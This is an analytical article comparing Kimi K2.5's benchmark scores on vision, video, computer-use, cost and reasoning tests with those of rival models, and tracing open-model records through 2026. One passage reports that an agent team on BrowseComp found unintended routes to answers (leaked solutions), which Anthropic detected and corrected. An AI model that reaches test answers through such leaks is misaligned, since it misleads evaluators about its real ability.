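K2.5 processes a video as a series of still frames. For VideoMMMU, Moonshot sampled 128 frames at equal intervals, or about one every four seconds in a video of average length. MoonViT-3D, the part of the model that processes images, divides each frame into small patches and handles up to four consecutive frames together, so it can relate patches across frames. It then averages the patches at the same position, so four frames take up the space of one.

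This compression matters most for long videos, where Moonshot used 2,048 frames at a lower resolution. A context window of 256,000 tokens would leave at most 125 tokens per frame without the compression, but allows up to 500 for each group of four frames with it. Averaging could blur fine detail when the picture changes within a group, but Moonshot does not report a test without the compression.

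Moonshot says it gave K2.5 video frames for VideoMMMU but does not mention sound or a transcript. Some of the benchmark's perception questions depend on what the speaker says, and Hu and colleagues found that transcripts raised the perception and comprehension scores of the two models they tested. K2.5 might therefore have scored higher with a transcript.

### All the image and video tests

The table gives the scores in percent. An asterisk marks a score that Moonshot measured itself.

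| Test | What it covers | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking (xhigh) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | University subjects, harder version | 78.5 | 74.0 | 79.5* | 81.0 |
| MMMU | University subjects | 84.3 | 80.7 | 86.7* | 87.5* |
| CharXiv | Charts from scientific papers | 77.5 | 67.2* | 82.1 | 81.4 |
| MathVision | Mathematics with images | 84.2 | 77.1* | 83.0 | 86.1* |
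| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 90.1 | 80.2* | 82.8* | 89.8* |
| SimpleVQA | Facts about what an image shows | 71.2 | 69.7* | 55.8* | 69.7* |
| WorldVQA | Recognising particular things and places | 46.3 | 36.8 | 28.0 | 47.4 |
| ZeroBench | Extremely hard visual puzzles | 9 | 3* | 9* | 8* |
| ZeroBench, with tools | The same puzzles | 11 | 9* | 7* | 12* |
| BabyVision | Visual reasoning that needs little language | 36.5 | 14.2 | 34.4 | 49.7 |
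| BLINK | Basic perception | 78.9 | 68.8* | – | 78.7* |
| MMVP | Basic perception | 87.0 | 80.0* | 83.0* | 90.0* |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | Converting documents to text | 88.8 | 87.7* | 85.7 | 88.5 |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | 92.3 | 86.5* | 80.7* | 90.3* |
| InfoVQA | Questions about infographics | 92.6 | 76.9* | 84* | 57.2* |
| VideoMMMU | Learning from lectures | 86.6 | 84.4* | 85.9 | 87.6 |
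| MMVU | Expert-level questions on videos | 80.4 | 77.3* | 80.8* | 77.5* |
| MotionBench | Fine detail of movement | 70.4 | 60.3* | 64.8* | 70.3 |
| Video-MME | General video questions, with subtitles | 87.4 | 77.6* | 86.0* | 88.4* |
| LongVideoBench | Long videos | 79.8 | 67.2* | 76.5* | 77.7* |
| LVBench | Very long videos | 75.9 | 57.3 | – | 73.5* |

K2.5 leads outright in nine of the 21 image and video rows: six of the 15 for images and three of the six for video. It also ties with GPT-5.2 on ZeroBench without tools. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also counts nine top scores, but out of 17 tests.

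Four of K2.5's nine outright leads, on MathVista, BLINK, OmniDocBench and MotionBench, are 0.3 points or less. On seven of the nine tests, Moonshot itself measured the score of the closed model in second place. K2.5 did not come first on any of the three tests for which OpenAI published a GPT-5.2 score (MMMU-Pro, CharXiv and VideoMMMU).

K2.5 did best on documents, where it led all three tests. When Moonshot trained it to read text in images, the reward depended on edit distance, the number of characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the output. OmniDocBench, one of the three tests, uses nearly the same measure. This overlap doesn't make the skill less useful for digitising documents.

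The lead on InfoVQA is harder to trust. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 57.2% in Moonshot's rerun, 32.3 points below the open model Qwen3-VL, although Gemini scored about 90% on the other two document tests. Its low score is more likely due to a fault in the rerun than to an inability to read infographics.

K2.5 was furthest behind on BabyVision, at 36.5% against Gemini's 49.7%. On CharXiv, it trailed GPT-5.2 by 4.6 points and Gemini by 3.9. On WorldVQA, which Moonshot created, it came second, 1.1 points behind Gemini.

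K2.5 scored higher than Qwen3-VL, the only other open model in this part of the table, on every benchmark where Qwen3-VL has a score. The smallest gap was 2.7 points, on MMVP.

### Correcting for GPT-5.2's missing answers

In its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot gives GPT-5.2's failure rate on these tests as about 10%. A rough correction shows how much the missing answers lowered its scores. Suppose GPT-5.2 fails to answer a share *f* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the others right. Moonshot's score *s* is then

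*s* = *a*(1 − *f*), so *a* = *s* / (1 − *f*)

If GPT-5.2 would have done as well on the questions it failed to answer as on the ones it answered, *a* is its true score. With *f* = 0.1, *a* is Moonshot's score for GPT-5.2 divided by 0.9. The table applies this to seven reruns in which K2.5 finished ahead of GPT-5.2. The last column gives the failure rate at which the two models would tie.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2, as reported | GPT-5.2, corrected | Failure rate for a tie |
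|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongVideoBench | 79.8 | 76.5 | 85.0 | 4.1% |
| MMVP | 87.0 | 83.0 | 92.2 | 4.6% |
| MotionBench | 70.4 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 8.0% |
| MathVista | 90.1 | 82.8 | 92.0 | 8.1% |
| InfoVQA | 92.6 | 84 | 93.3 | 9.3% |
| OCRBench | 92.3 | 80.7 | 89.7 | 12.6% |
| SimpleVQA | 71.2 | 55.8 | 62.0 | 21.6% |

After the correction, GPT-5.2 passes K2.5 on the first five tests but still trails it on OCRBench and SimpleVQA. K2.5's outright leads fall from nine to five, and GPT-5.2 has no score on two of those five, BLINK and LVBench.

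The correction is probably too generous to GPT-5.2 on some tests. It would raise the model's MMMU score from 86.7% to 96.3%, far above Gemini's 87.5% and the 88.6% that Yue and colleagues list for high-performing human experts. Either the failure rate was lower on MMMU, or GPT-5.2 tended to fail on harder questions, perhaps because it reasoned about them for longer. If GPT-5.2 had answered only half of the missing questions correctly, each score would rise by five points, and it would pass K2.5 only on LongVideoBench and MMVP.

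If Moonshot measured GPT-5.2's 83.0% on MathVision, the correction would raise it to about 92%, well above K2.5's 84.2%. The origin of the score is unclear, because it has no asterisk and OpenAI's announcement does not list MathVision. The correction does not apply to scores that OpenAI published, including the 79.5% on MMMU-Pro, even though that score has an asterisk in Moonshot's table.

Counting empty responses as failures is reasonable for someone choosing a service, since a model that often returns nothing is a real problem. But the uncorrected scores understate how well GPT-5.2 understands images.

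### ZeroBench and the use of tools

Without tools, K2.5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 9% on ZeroBench and Gemini scored 8%. With tools, Gemini scored 12% and K2.5 scored 11%. K2.5 was clearly ahead only of Opus without tools, by six points, and of Qwen3-VL. *Kimi K2.5* describes the model as "substantially ahead of competing models" on the benchmark, which its own table does not support.

Other descriptions in the technical report are also too strong. The Kimi Team list K2.5's 77.5% on CharXiv among its "outstanding results", but it came third of four. They also claim new world records on long videos. Their table supports this for LongVideoBench and LVBench, but Gemini 3 Pro was ahead by 1.0 point on Video-MME, which Moonshot groups with the long-video tests.

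Tools help because a model can use code to measure things in an image that it cannot judge reliably by eye. In one of Moonshot's demonstrations, K2.5 solved a maze by converting the image to black and white pixels, marking the start and finish, and running a standard search for the shortest path. To prepare K2.5 for reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained it on text-only example answers. In early experiments, adding image examples gave much worse results on visual tasks with tools.

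Moonshot gives K2.5's score with tools only for ZeroBench. OpenAI reports that using Python raised GPT-5.2's score from 82.1% to 88.7% on CharXiv, but only from 79.5% to 80.4% on MMMU-Pro. Moonshot's table therefore doesn't show how K2.5 would compare at reading charts with code tools.

### Computer use

In OSWorld-Verified, a model operates a real computer environment to complete tasks. WebArena is a similar test on websites. The table gives the success rates in percent.

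| Model | OSWorld-Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3 | 63.4* |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 38.1 | 26.4* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.7* | – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (xhigh) | 8.6* | – |

K2.5 was 3.0 points behind Opus on OSWorld-Verified and 4.5 behind on WebArena. The Kimi Team call K2.5's computer use "state-of-the-art" but also describe Opus as the current leader. Each score comes from a single run.

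At each step, Moonshot's harness sent the model a screenshot. The model had to write its reasoning, describe its next action, such as clicking a point on the screen, and give a short piece of Python code to carry it out. It could see the three latest screenshots and all its earlier reasoning, and it had up to 100 steps.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro may have failed because this format was unfamiliar. If a button is in the middle of a screen 1,920 pixels wide, the code has to click at 960. A model used to giving positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000 would answer 500 and miss, even though it had found the button. K2.5 had a clear advantage because Moonshot trained it on screenshots and recorded actions from desktop computers, phones and websites.

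Other results make it unlikely that 8.6% reflects GPT-5.2's ability. The Kimi Team itself cites 42.9% on OSWorld-Verified for Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, which ran on the older model o3. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 scored 86.3% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding detailed screenshots of professional software. GPT-5.2 used Python for that score, and OpenAI notes that scores are much lower without it. In Moonshot's harness, the code was for controlling the computer, so GPT-5.2 may have been unable to enlarge or analyse a screenshot.

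Missing responses could have lowered GPT-5.2's score much more on computer-use tasks than on single questions. If GPT-5.2 failed to respond at 10% of the steps and each failure ended the task, it would get through a 20-step task only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the time. This is only a possibility, since Moonshot doesn't give a failure rate for computer use or explain how its harness handled a missing response. Missing responses would not explain Gemini's 20.7%, because Moonshot reports none for Gemini.

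The comparison with Opus is more informative. Opus's 66.3% on OSWorld-Verified has no asterisk, so it presumably comes from a public source with a different set-up. Moonshot itself measured Opus's 63.4% on WebArena. Opus still scored higher than K2.5, even though Moonshot limited it to general computer-use tools, without the browser tools that Anthropic had allowed. K2.5 scored 0.8 points above Operator's 58.1% on WebArena, but Moonshot had corrected errors in the test's scoring scripts, which could explain such a small difference.

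## What did outside testers find, and what did the scores cost?

Artificial Analysis tested K2.5 in time for its launch and ranked it first among open-weight models, slightly behind its three closed rivals. On a test of office work, K2.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro but lost to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 led K2.5 by far more than they did on any test in Moonshot's table. Running K2.5 through the whole Artificial Analysis index cost less than a quarter as much as running Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

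### The overall index

Artificial Analysis combines its main tests into one number, the Intelligence Index. K2.5 scored 47 on version 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Three weeks earlier, GPT-5.2 at xhigh had scored 50, Opus 4.5 49 and Gemini 3 Pro 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. These scores apply only to version 4.0, which Artificial Analysis used from January to June 2026. The top score on the previous version was 73, and later versions use different tests.

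Version 4.0 of the index has ten tests in four equally weighted categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. Four of the ten also appear in Moonshot's table: Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA-Diamond, SciCode and GDPval-AA (the test of office work). The others include 44 difficult command-line tasks, 114 simulated calls to a phone company's help desk, and a set of physics research problems. The index does not include BrowseComp or the other web-search tests on which K2.5 did best.

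Artificial Analysis runs every model itself under the same rules. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows up to 30 retries when a model's service fails, and the company withholds results affected by persistent failures. Moonshot allowed only three retries in its image and video tests.

The company estimates a 95% margin of less than one percent for the index, based on repeated runs, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. K2.5's three-point deficit to GPT-5.2 is therefore unlikely to come from variation between runs. Its one-point deficit to Gemini is less certain, since both scores are rounded. The margin doesn't account for the choice of tests, which matters more here because a different set of ten could easily change the order of four models with such close scores.

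#### Knowledge and guessing

One of the ten tests, AA-Omniscience, has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining, and the total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. K2.5 scored −11, Opus 4.5 scored 10 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 13.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which appears to be the share of questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. If *a* is the share of right answers and *h* is the hallucination rate, then

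score = 100 × ( *a* − *h*(1 − *a*) )

Gemini had *a* = 0.54 and *h* = 0.88, which gives 13.5, and Opus had 0.43 and 0.58, which gives 9.9. Both results match the published scores. Artificial Analysis's launch-day article, *Kimi K2.5*, gives K2.5 a hallucination rate of 64%, so K2.5 must have answered about 32% of the questions correctly, got about 43% wrong and declined the remaining quarter.

This agrees with Moonshot's own results on SimpleQA Verified, where K2.5 also answered far fewer questions correctly than Gemini. Gemini guessed much more often than K2.5 when it lacked the correct answer, but it got so many more questions right that it still scored higher.

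### Office work

GDPval-AA tests whether a model can produce office work. It uses 220 tasks that OpenAI wrote with professionals from 44 occupations. In one, the model acts as a department supervisor in an electronics shop and must write a daily task list. Staff will divide the tasks, initial each one when it is done and have a manager sign it off. Other tasks require spreadsheets, slides or diagrams.

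Each model works in Stirrup, a harness written by Artificial Analysis that provides a command line and web access. A judge model then compares two finished pieces of work, without being told which models produced them, and records a win, loss or tie. At K2.5's launch the judge was Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

Artificial Analysis turns these verdicts into Elo ratings, a system invented for chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If model A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and model B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected win rate is

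*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

with a tie usually counted as half a win. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

K2.5 entered the list at 1309. Nine days later, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 was at 1462 and Opus 4.5 was at 1416, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. K2.5 was 153 points below GPT-5.2, so its expected win rate against that model was 1 / (1 + 10<sup>0.3825</sup>), or 29%. Its expected win rate against Opus 4.5 was 35%.

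Ratings change as new models are added and as Artificial Analysis revises its method, so they are best compared on a single day. An archived copy of the *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* from 6 March 2026 lists K2.5 at 1289. The table shows K2.5's expected win rate against each of the other models.

| Model | Rating | Margin of error | K2.5's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (xhigh) | 1462 | 1430–1498 | 27% |
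| Claude Opus 4.5, without thinking | 1416 | 1384–1449 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 1400 | 1375–1434 | 35% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking mode | 1289 | 1257–1323 | – |
| GLM-4.7 | 1207 | 1179–1237 | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 1201 | 1167–1231 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1198 | 1171–1227 | 63% |

K2.5's range does not overlap with any of the others, so its place between the two groups is fairly secure. An AI judge may rate work that resembles its own more highly, but that bias would have helped Gemini, which still finished below K2.5. Artificial Analysis later replaced the single judge with a panel of three models.

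K2.5 did almost as well in non-thinking mode, at 1283. GPT-5.2 rated 1235 without thinking, below K2.5 in either mode, and gained 227 points from thinking at xhigh. Moonshot likewise found that K2.5 didn't need long reasoning for SWE-bench. K2.5 seems to gain much less from thinking than GPT-5.2 on work of this kind.

The GDPval-AA row in Moonshot's main table gives 48 for GPT-5.2, 45 for Opus, 41 for K2.5 and 35 for Gemini. These look like rescaled ratings rather than separate measurements. For another of its tests, Artificial Analysis converts a rating to an index score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. The same conversion, in percent, gives 48.1 for GPT-5.2's 1462, 40.5 for K2.5's 1309 and 35.1 for Gemini's 1201. The row therefore adds no new evidence, and its numbers are not percentages of tasks solved.

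### Unfamiliar puzzles

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, every shape slides towards the wall of its own colour unless it has a hole. The puzzles need only basic ideas about objects, numbers and space, and each has its own rule, so a model cannot look up the answer.

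The organisers, ARC Prize, score commercial models on 120 unpublished puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that they call this set "semi-private" because testing a model through its maker's service reveals the puzzles to that company.

K2.5 scored 11.8%. ARC Prize lists Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, and *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports 52.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking at xhigh. GPT-5.2's lead over K2.5 is 41.1 points, more than seven times its standard error of about 5.4 points by the simple formula. Opus's lead is 25.8 points, nearly five times its standard error. In Moonshot's table, K2.5 never trails GPT-5.2 by more than 7 points or Opus by more than 10.

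Part of the contrast could come from tests on which every model scores around 90%, which leaves little room for a large gap. Comparing odds instead of percentages allows for this, and the ARC-AGI-2 gap is still much wider. GPT-5.2's odds of solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle were 0.529 / 0.471, or 1.12, and K2.5's were 0.118 / 0.882, or 0.13, so GPT-5.2's odds were about 8.4 times as good. On GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-5.2 led by 4.8 points, its odds were only 1.7 times as good.

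A general weakness in visual reasoning doesn't explain it well either. On BabyVision, K2.5 scored 2.1 points above GPT-5.2.

The novelty of the puzzles is a better explanation. Developers can write practice tasks that closely resemble exam questions, web searches or GitHub issues, and Moonshot did so on a large scale. Such practice should help less when every puzzle has a new rule. On this view, ARC-AGI-2 exposes a real weakness that Moonshot's table doesn't show because it omits that test.

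But developers can also practise for ARC-AGI-2, and the test's history suggests that a high score partly reflects how much effort a company put into it. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, scored 17.6%. GPT-5.2 tripled that a month later, while most of its gains elsewhere were far smaller. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how a company called Poetiq put GPT-5.2 in a harness of its own and reached 75%, above the average human score of 60%. (Poetiq did not use the semi-private puzzles, so that score isn't directly comparable with 52.9%.)

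K2.5's 11.8% on ARC-AGI-2 is only 1.3 standard errors below GPT-5.1's score. On GDPval-AA, K2.5 was somewhat ahead of GPT-5.1, which rated 1235 at its high setting. Together, the two tests suggest that K2.5 was about one OpenAI release behind GPT-5.2, and that GPT-5.2 brought an unusually large improvement on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize also marks a puzzle as wrong if the model doesn't finish its answer, which may have lowered K2.5's score if it ran out of tokens. This could plausibly explain most of the 41-point gap only if K2.5 failed to finish about half of the puzzles or more.

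### The cost of a full run

Moonshot says in its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, that the model delivers strong results on Humanity's Last Exam, BrowseComp and SWE-bench Verified "at a fraction of the cost". Artificial Analysis's figures support the general claim. The table gives prices in US dollars per million tokens and the cost of running the whole index once.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Output tokens used | Cost of the run |
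|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.60 | $3.00 | 89 million | $371 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | about 29 million | $1,510 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (xhigh) | $1.75 | $14.00 | 130 million | $2,304 |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives GPT-5.2's figures for the run and the comparison used to derive Opus 4.5's token count. Running Opus 4.5 cost 4.1 times as much as running K2.5, and GPT-5.2 cost 6.2 times as much. Gemini 3 Pro's run cost $988, 2.7 times as much as K2.5's, and scored one point higher.

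K2.5 was relatively expensive for an open model. Its run cost more than five times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2's, which puts DeepSeek's below about $74.

The price difference is larger for GPT-5.2 Pro, which tied with K2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Pro costs 35 times as much as K2.5 per input token and 56 times as much per output token. These ratios do not give the difference in cost per question, because two models can use very different numbers of tokens on the same question.

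### Price per token and price per task

A customer pays for the tokens the model reads and the tokens it writes, including its hidden reasoning:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

This is why the cheapest model per token may not be the cheapest per task. Opus 4.5's output price is 8.3 times K2.5's, but Opus wrote a third as many tokens on the index, so its run cost 4.1 times as much. GPT-5.2's output price is 4.7 times K2.5's, but it wrote almost 50% more tokens than K2.5, so its run cost 6.2 times as much, the most of the three.

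The cost ranking can change with the task. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus cost more than GPT-5.2, at $2.20 per puzzle compared with $1.90.

About 82 million of K2.5's 89 million output tokens on the index were reasoning tokens. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, compares the average length of K2.5's answers with those of other models. The table gives these averages in thousands of output tokens.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
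|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only, no tools | 24 | 29 | 13 | 21 |
| AIME 2025 | 25 | 30 | 15 | 16 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 36 | 37 | 18 | 27 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 14 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 18 | 25 | 13 | 16 |

On the exam's text questions, K2.5 used 1.8 times as many tokens as Gemini and answered fewer correctly (31.5% against 38.4%). Its 24,000 tokens per question cost about 7 cents. K2.5 has a lower output price than Gemini, but because it uses more tokens, its cost advantage per question is only a little over half its price advantage per token.

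Long answers also take time. Artificial Analysis measured about 39 tokens per second on Moonshot's service, which is slow for an open model of this size. At that rate, an average exam answer takes just over ten minutes.

#### Training for shorter answers

Moonshot tried to shorten its models' reasoning with a training method called Toggle. For each problem, it set a token budget based on the lengths of the model's correct answers. Training then alternated between two phases. In the first, a correct answer that exceeded the budget received no reward if the model already solved that problem often enough. In the second, the budget did not apply.

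The second phase is there because a model trained only on tight budgets learns to stop early, even on hard problems where more reasoning would help. When the Kimi Team tried Toggle on Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's output became 25–30% shorter with little loss of accuracy. Much of the removed text was repeated checking and mechanical arithmetic.

The saving looks smaller in the finished model. K2.5 used 14% fewer reasoning tokens than K2 Thinking on the Artificial Analysis index, though the two models differ in many other ways. K2.5 used about half as many as GLM-4.7, which used 160 million.

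#### Long tasks with tools

Input matters more when a model works in many steps, because it normally rereads everything in its context window at each one. Suppose a web search takes 50 steps and each step adds 4,000 tokens, of which the model writes 1,000. The first step starts with almost nothing to reread and the last starts with 196,000 tokens. The total input is

4,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 4.9 million tokens

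and the output is only 50,000. At list prices the search costs $3.09 with K2.5, $9.28 with GPT-5.2 and $25.75 with Opus. K2.5's reading accounts for 95% of its bill. Many services charge less for text the model has already read, which would reduce all three figures.

The same arithmetic applies to the methods behind K2.5's best BrowseComp scores. Under discard-all, a failed 50-step attempt followed by another 50-step attempt costs $6.18, twice as much as one attempt. A single 100-step search would cost about $12, if it fit in the context window, because the later steps would reread a much longer history. Deleting the history therefore saves money per step, even though it leads to more steps.

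Moonshot says Agent Swarm can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls. On the same assumptions, a task in which 100 sub-agents took 15 steps each would cost about $30, ten times as much as the single search. Few tasks would need that many sub-agents, but Moonshot does not report how many tokens the swarm used to score 78.4%, and the index does not test the swarm. K2.5 was cheap in ordinary use, but the cost of its BrowseComp scores is unknown.

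### Why another copy may score lower

Artificial Analysis lists 17 services that offer K2.5. The parameters are the same everywhere at first, but the scores may not be.

Moonshot released the model with most of its parameters stored in four bits each, which keeps the download to about 595 gigabytes. It designed the model for this format, so a downloaded copy isn't a degraded version of a better original. A host could still make the model less accurate by compressing it further or by making mistakes in the software that runs it.

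Length limits are a simpler cause. Moonshot allowed up to 96,000 tokens per answer on its hardest reasoning tests. K2.5's solutions to IMO-AnswerBench problems average 36,000 tokens, so a host that stops every answer at 32,000 would cut off many of them. A smaller context window would cause similar problems on long searches.

Moonshot ran most tests at a temperature of 1.0, a setting users can change that controls how random the choice of words is. A program with a different default may get different results. Besides the downloaded model, a user needs Moonshot's tools, instructions and context management to repeat the 74.9% on BrowseComp. Without them, the score may be lower even on a host that passes Vendor Verifier, Moonshot's accuracy checker.

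## How long did the January 2026 records stand?

Nine days after Moonshot announced K2.5, Anthropic released a model that beat it on both Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp. Moonshot's later models also passed K2.5, and by July they had caught up with the best closed models on BrowseComp but not on the exam. Most estimates put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, and roughly twice that on private tests. The gap in January was unusually small on the exam, but not on broader measures.

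### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic claimed the lead on both tests when it released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The model scored 53.1% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 84.0% on BrowseComp. Anthropic's improved check for leaked answers later lowered these scores to 53.0% and 83.7%. After the correction, Opus 4.6 led K2.5 by 2.8 points on the exam (70 questions, or about two standard errors) and by 8.8 points on BrowseComp (112 questions, or more than five standard errors). It also beat GPT-5.2 Pro on both tests.

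On BrowseComp, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 summarise its work every 50,000 tokens, as on the exam, but allowed 10 million tokens in total instead of 3 million. That limit is 39 times the size of K2.5's context window. Moonshot used discard-all for K2.5 and published no overall limit.

Opus 4.6 didn't use its full token allowance on most questions, but the extra tokens helped substantially on very hard ones. The allowance doesn't explain the whole improvement, because Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.5 at the same average number of tokens. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a higher limit. Summarising had worked less well than deletion for DeepSeek-V3.2, so the best rule may depend on the model. Nobody has published a run of K2.5 with Anthropic's rule.

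Anthropic also tested a team of agents on BrowseComp. Its orchestrator could only launch sub-agents, each with a context window of 200,000 tokens. The team scored 86.6%, compared with 78.4% for K2.5's Agent Swarm. Each team scored only about three points higher than its own company's best single agent.

In the team run, Anthropic's improved check flagged 11 questions on which the team had found an unintended route to the answer. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The team still got eight right, so the correction lowered its score by 0.2 points. Leaks on that scale would not have changed the order of K2.5 and Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp.

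### The two tests through 2026

The table shows the best published score at each step, in percent, for closed models on general release and for open models. It leaves out scores from teams of agents and uses Anthropic's corrected figures. The scores come from developers' tables and press coverage, so a higher score published elsewhere may be missing.

| Date (2026) | New model | Exam with tools: best closed | Exam with tools: best open | BrowseComp: best closed | BrowseComp: best open |
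|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | 50.0 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 50.2 (Kimi K2.5) | 77.9 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 74.9 (Kimi K2.5) |
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 (Opus 4.6) | 50.2 (Kimi K2.5) | 83.7 (Opus 4.6) | 74.9 (Kimi K2.5) |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.0 (Opus 4.6) | 50.2 (Kimi K2.5) | 85.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 78.6 (Qwen3.5) |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 58.7 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 50.2 (Kimi K2.5) | 89.3 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 78.6 (Qwen3.5) |
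| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | 58.7 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 54.0 (Kimi K2.6) | 89.3 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 83.2 (Kimi K2.6) |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | 63.0 (Claude Fable 5) | 56.0 (Kimi K3) | 90.4 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 91.2 (Kimi K3) |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | – | – |

K2.5 held the BrowseComp record among open models for less than three weeks, until Alibaba's Qwen3.5 came out on 16 February. K2.5 kept the open-model record on the exam until April. The Decoder reported GPT-5.4 Pro's exam score and VentureBeat reported its BrowseComp score, both using OpenAI's figures.

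#### Kimi K2.6

The April release closely resembled the January one. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.6*, reports that K2.6 has the highest exam score with tools, ahead of Opus 4.6 (53.0%), GPT-5.4 (52.1%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (51.4%). Moonshot again compared its model with OpenAI's standard version. The card omits GPT-5.4 Pro, which had scored 4.7 points higher than K2.6 over six weeks earlier.

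K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5, and Moonshot tested both models on BrowseComp with the same instructions and discard-all rule, so K2.6's 8.3-point gain is better evidence of a stronger model than most comparisons between companies. With Agent Swarm, K2.6 scored 86.3%, almost the same as Anthropic's team of agents scored in February.

#### Kimi K3

In July, Moonshot was more cautious, writing in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. On the exam with tools, K3 scored 7.0 points lower than Fable 5.

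On BrowseComp, K3 had the highest score in Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, but it led Sol by only about ten questions, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Scores listed elsewhere make even that lead doubtful. Kylon gives 92.2% for Sol, perhaps for a different configuration, and by November the benchmark-tracking site LLM Reference had 91.9% for LongCat-2.5.

K3's context window holds about a million tokens, four times as many as K2.5's. K3 scored 90.4% on BrowseComp without context management and only 0.8 points more with it. Context management had raised K2.5's score by 14.3 points, which made January's BrowseComp scores hard to compare.

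#### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the tests Moonshot dropped

Moonshot appears to have stopped reporting both tests in October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* emphasises coding, 3D modelling and financial research. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists six results that Moonshot reported, none of them from either test. Two other tests from the January announcement had been left out earlier. VideoMMMU is missing from the K2.6 card, and SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped reporting in February, is missing from the K3 card.

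Moonshot has not given a reason. The best models score above 90% on BrowseComp, which leaves little room to separate them. The exam still separates them, and Artificial Analysis kept it in the October version of its index, which does not include BrowseComp. Franzen reports that in Artificial Analysis's runs of the exam, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, K3.1 Pro 52% and K3 47%. K3's score is much closer to the 43.5% Moonshot reported without tools than to the 56.0% with them, so the runs probably did not use tools and do not belong in the table.

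### Points behind and months behind

One way to measure how far an open model trails is to subtract its score from the best closed model's score on the same day. On 20 April, K2.6 was 58.7 − 54.0 = 4.7 points behind on the exam. Gaps on different tests can't be compared directly, because a point can be much harder to gain on one test than on another.

Counting the time until an open model matches an earlier closed one avoids that problem. Opus 4.6 scored 53.0% on the exam on 5 February. K2.6 was the first open model in the table to reach that level, 74 days later, which by this count puts open models about two and a half months behind.

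Another common method measures the lag from the release of the first closed model that equalled or beat the open model's score. GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, was the first to reach K2.6's 54.0%, so the lag was only 46 days. The two methods give different results because the record among closed models rises in jumps. Opus 4.6 fell just short of 54.0%, and the next closed record was far above it.

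By early December, nine months after GPT-5.4 Pro scored 58.7% on the exam, no open model in the table had matched it. K3.1 Pro may have, but Moonshot hasn't published the score. Averaging only the waits that have ended leaves out cases like this and can make the lag look shorter than it is.

### Estimates of the lag

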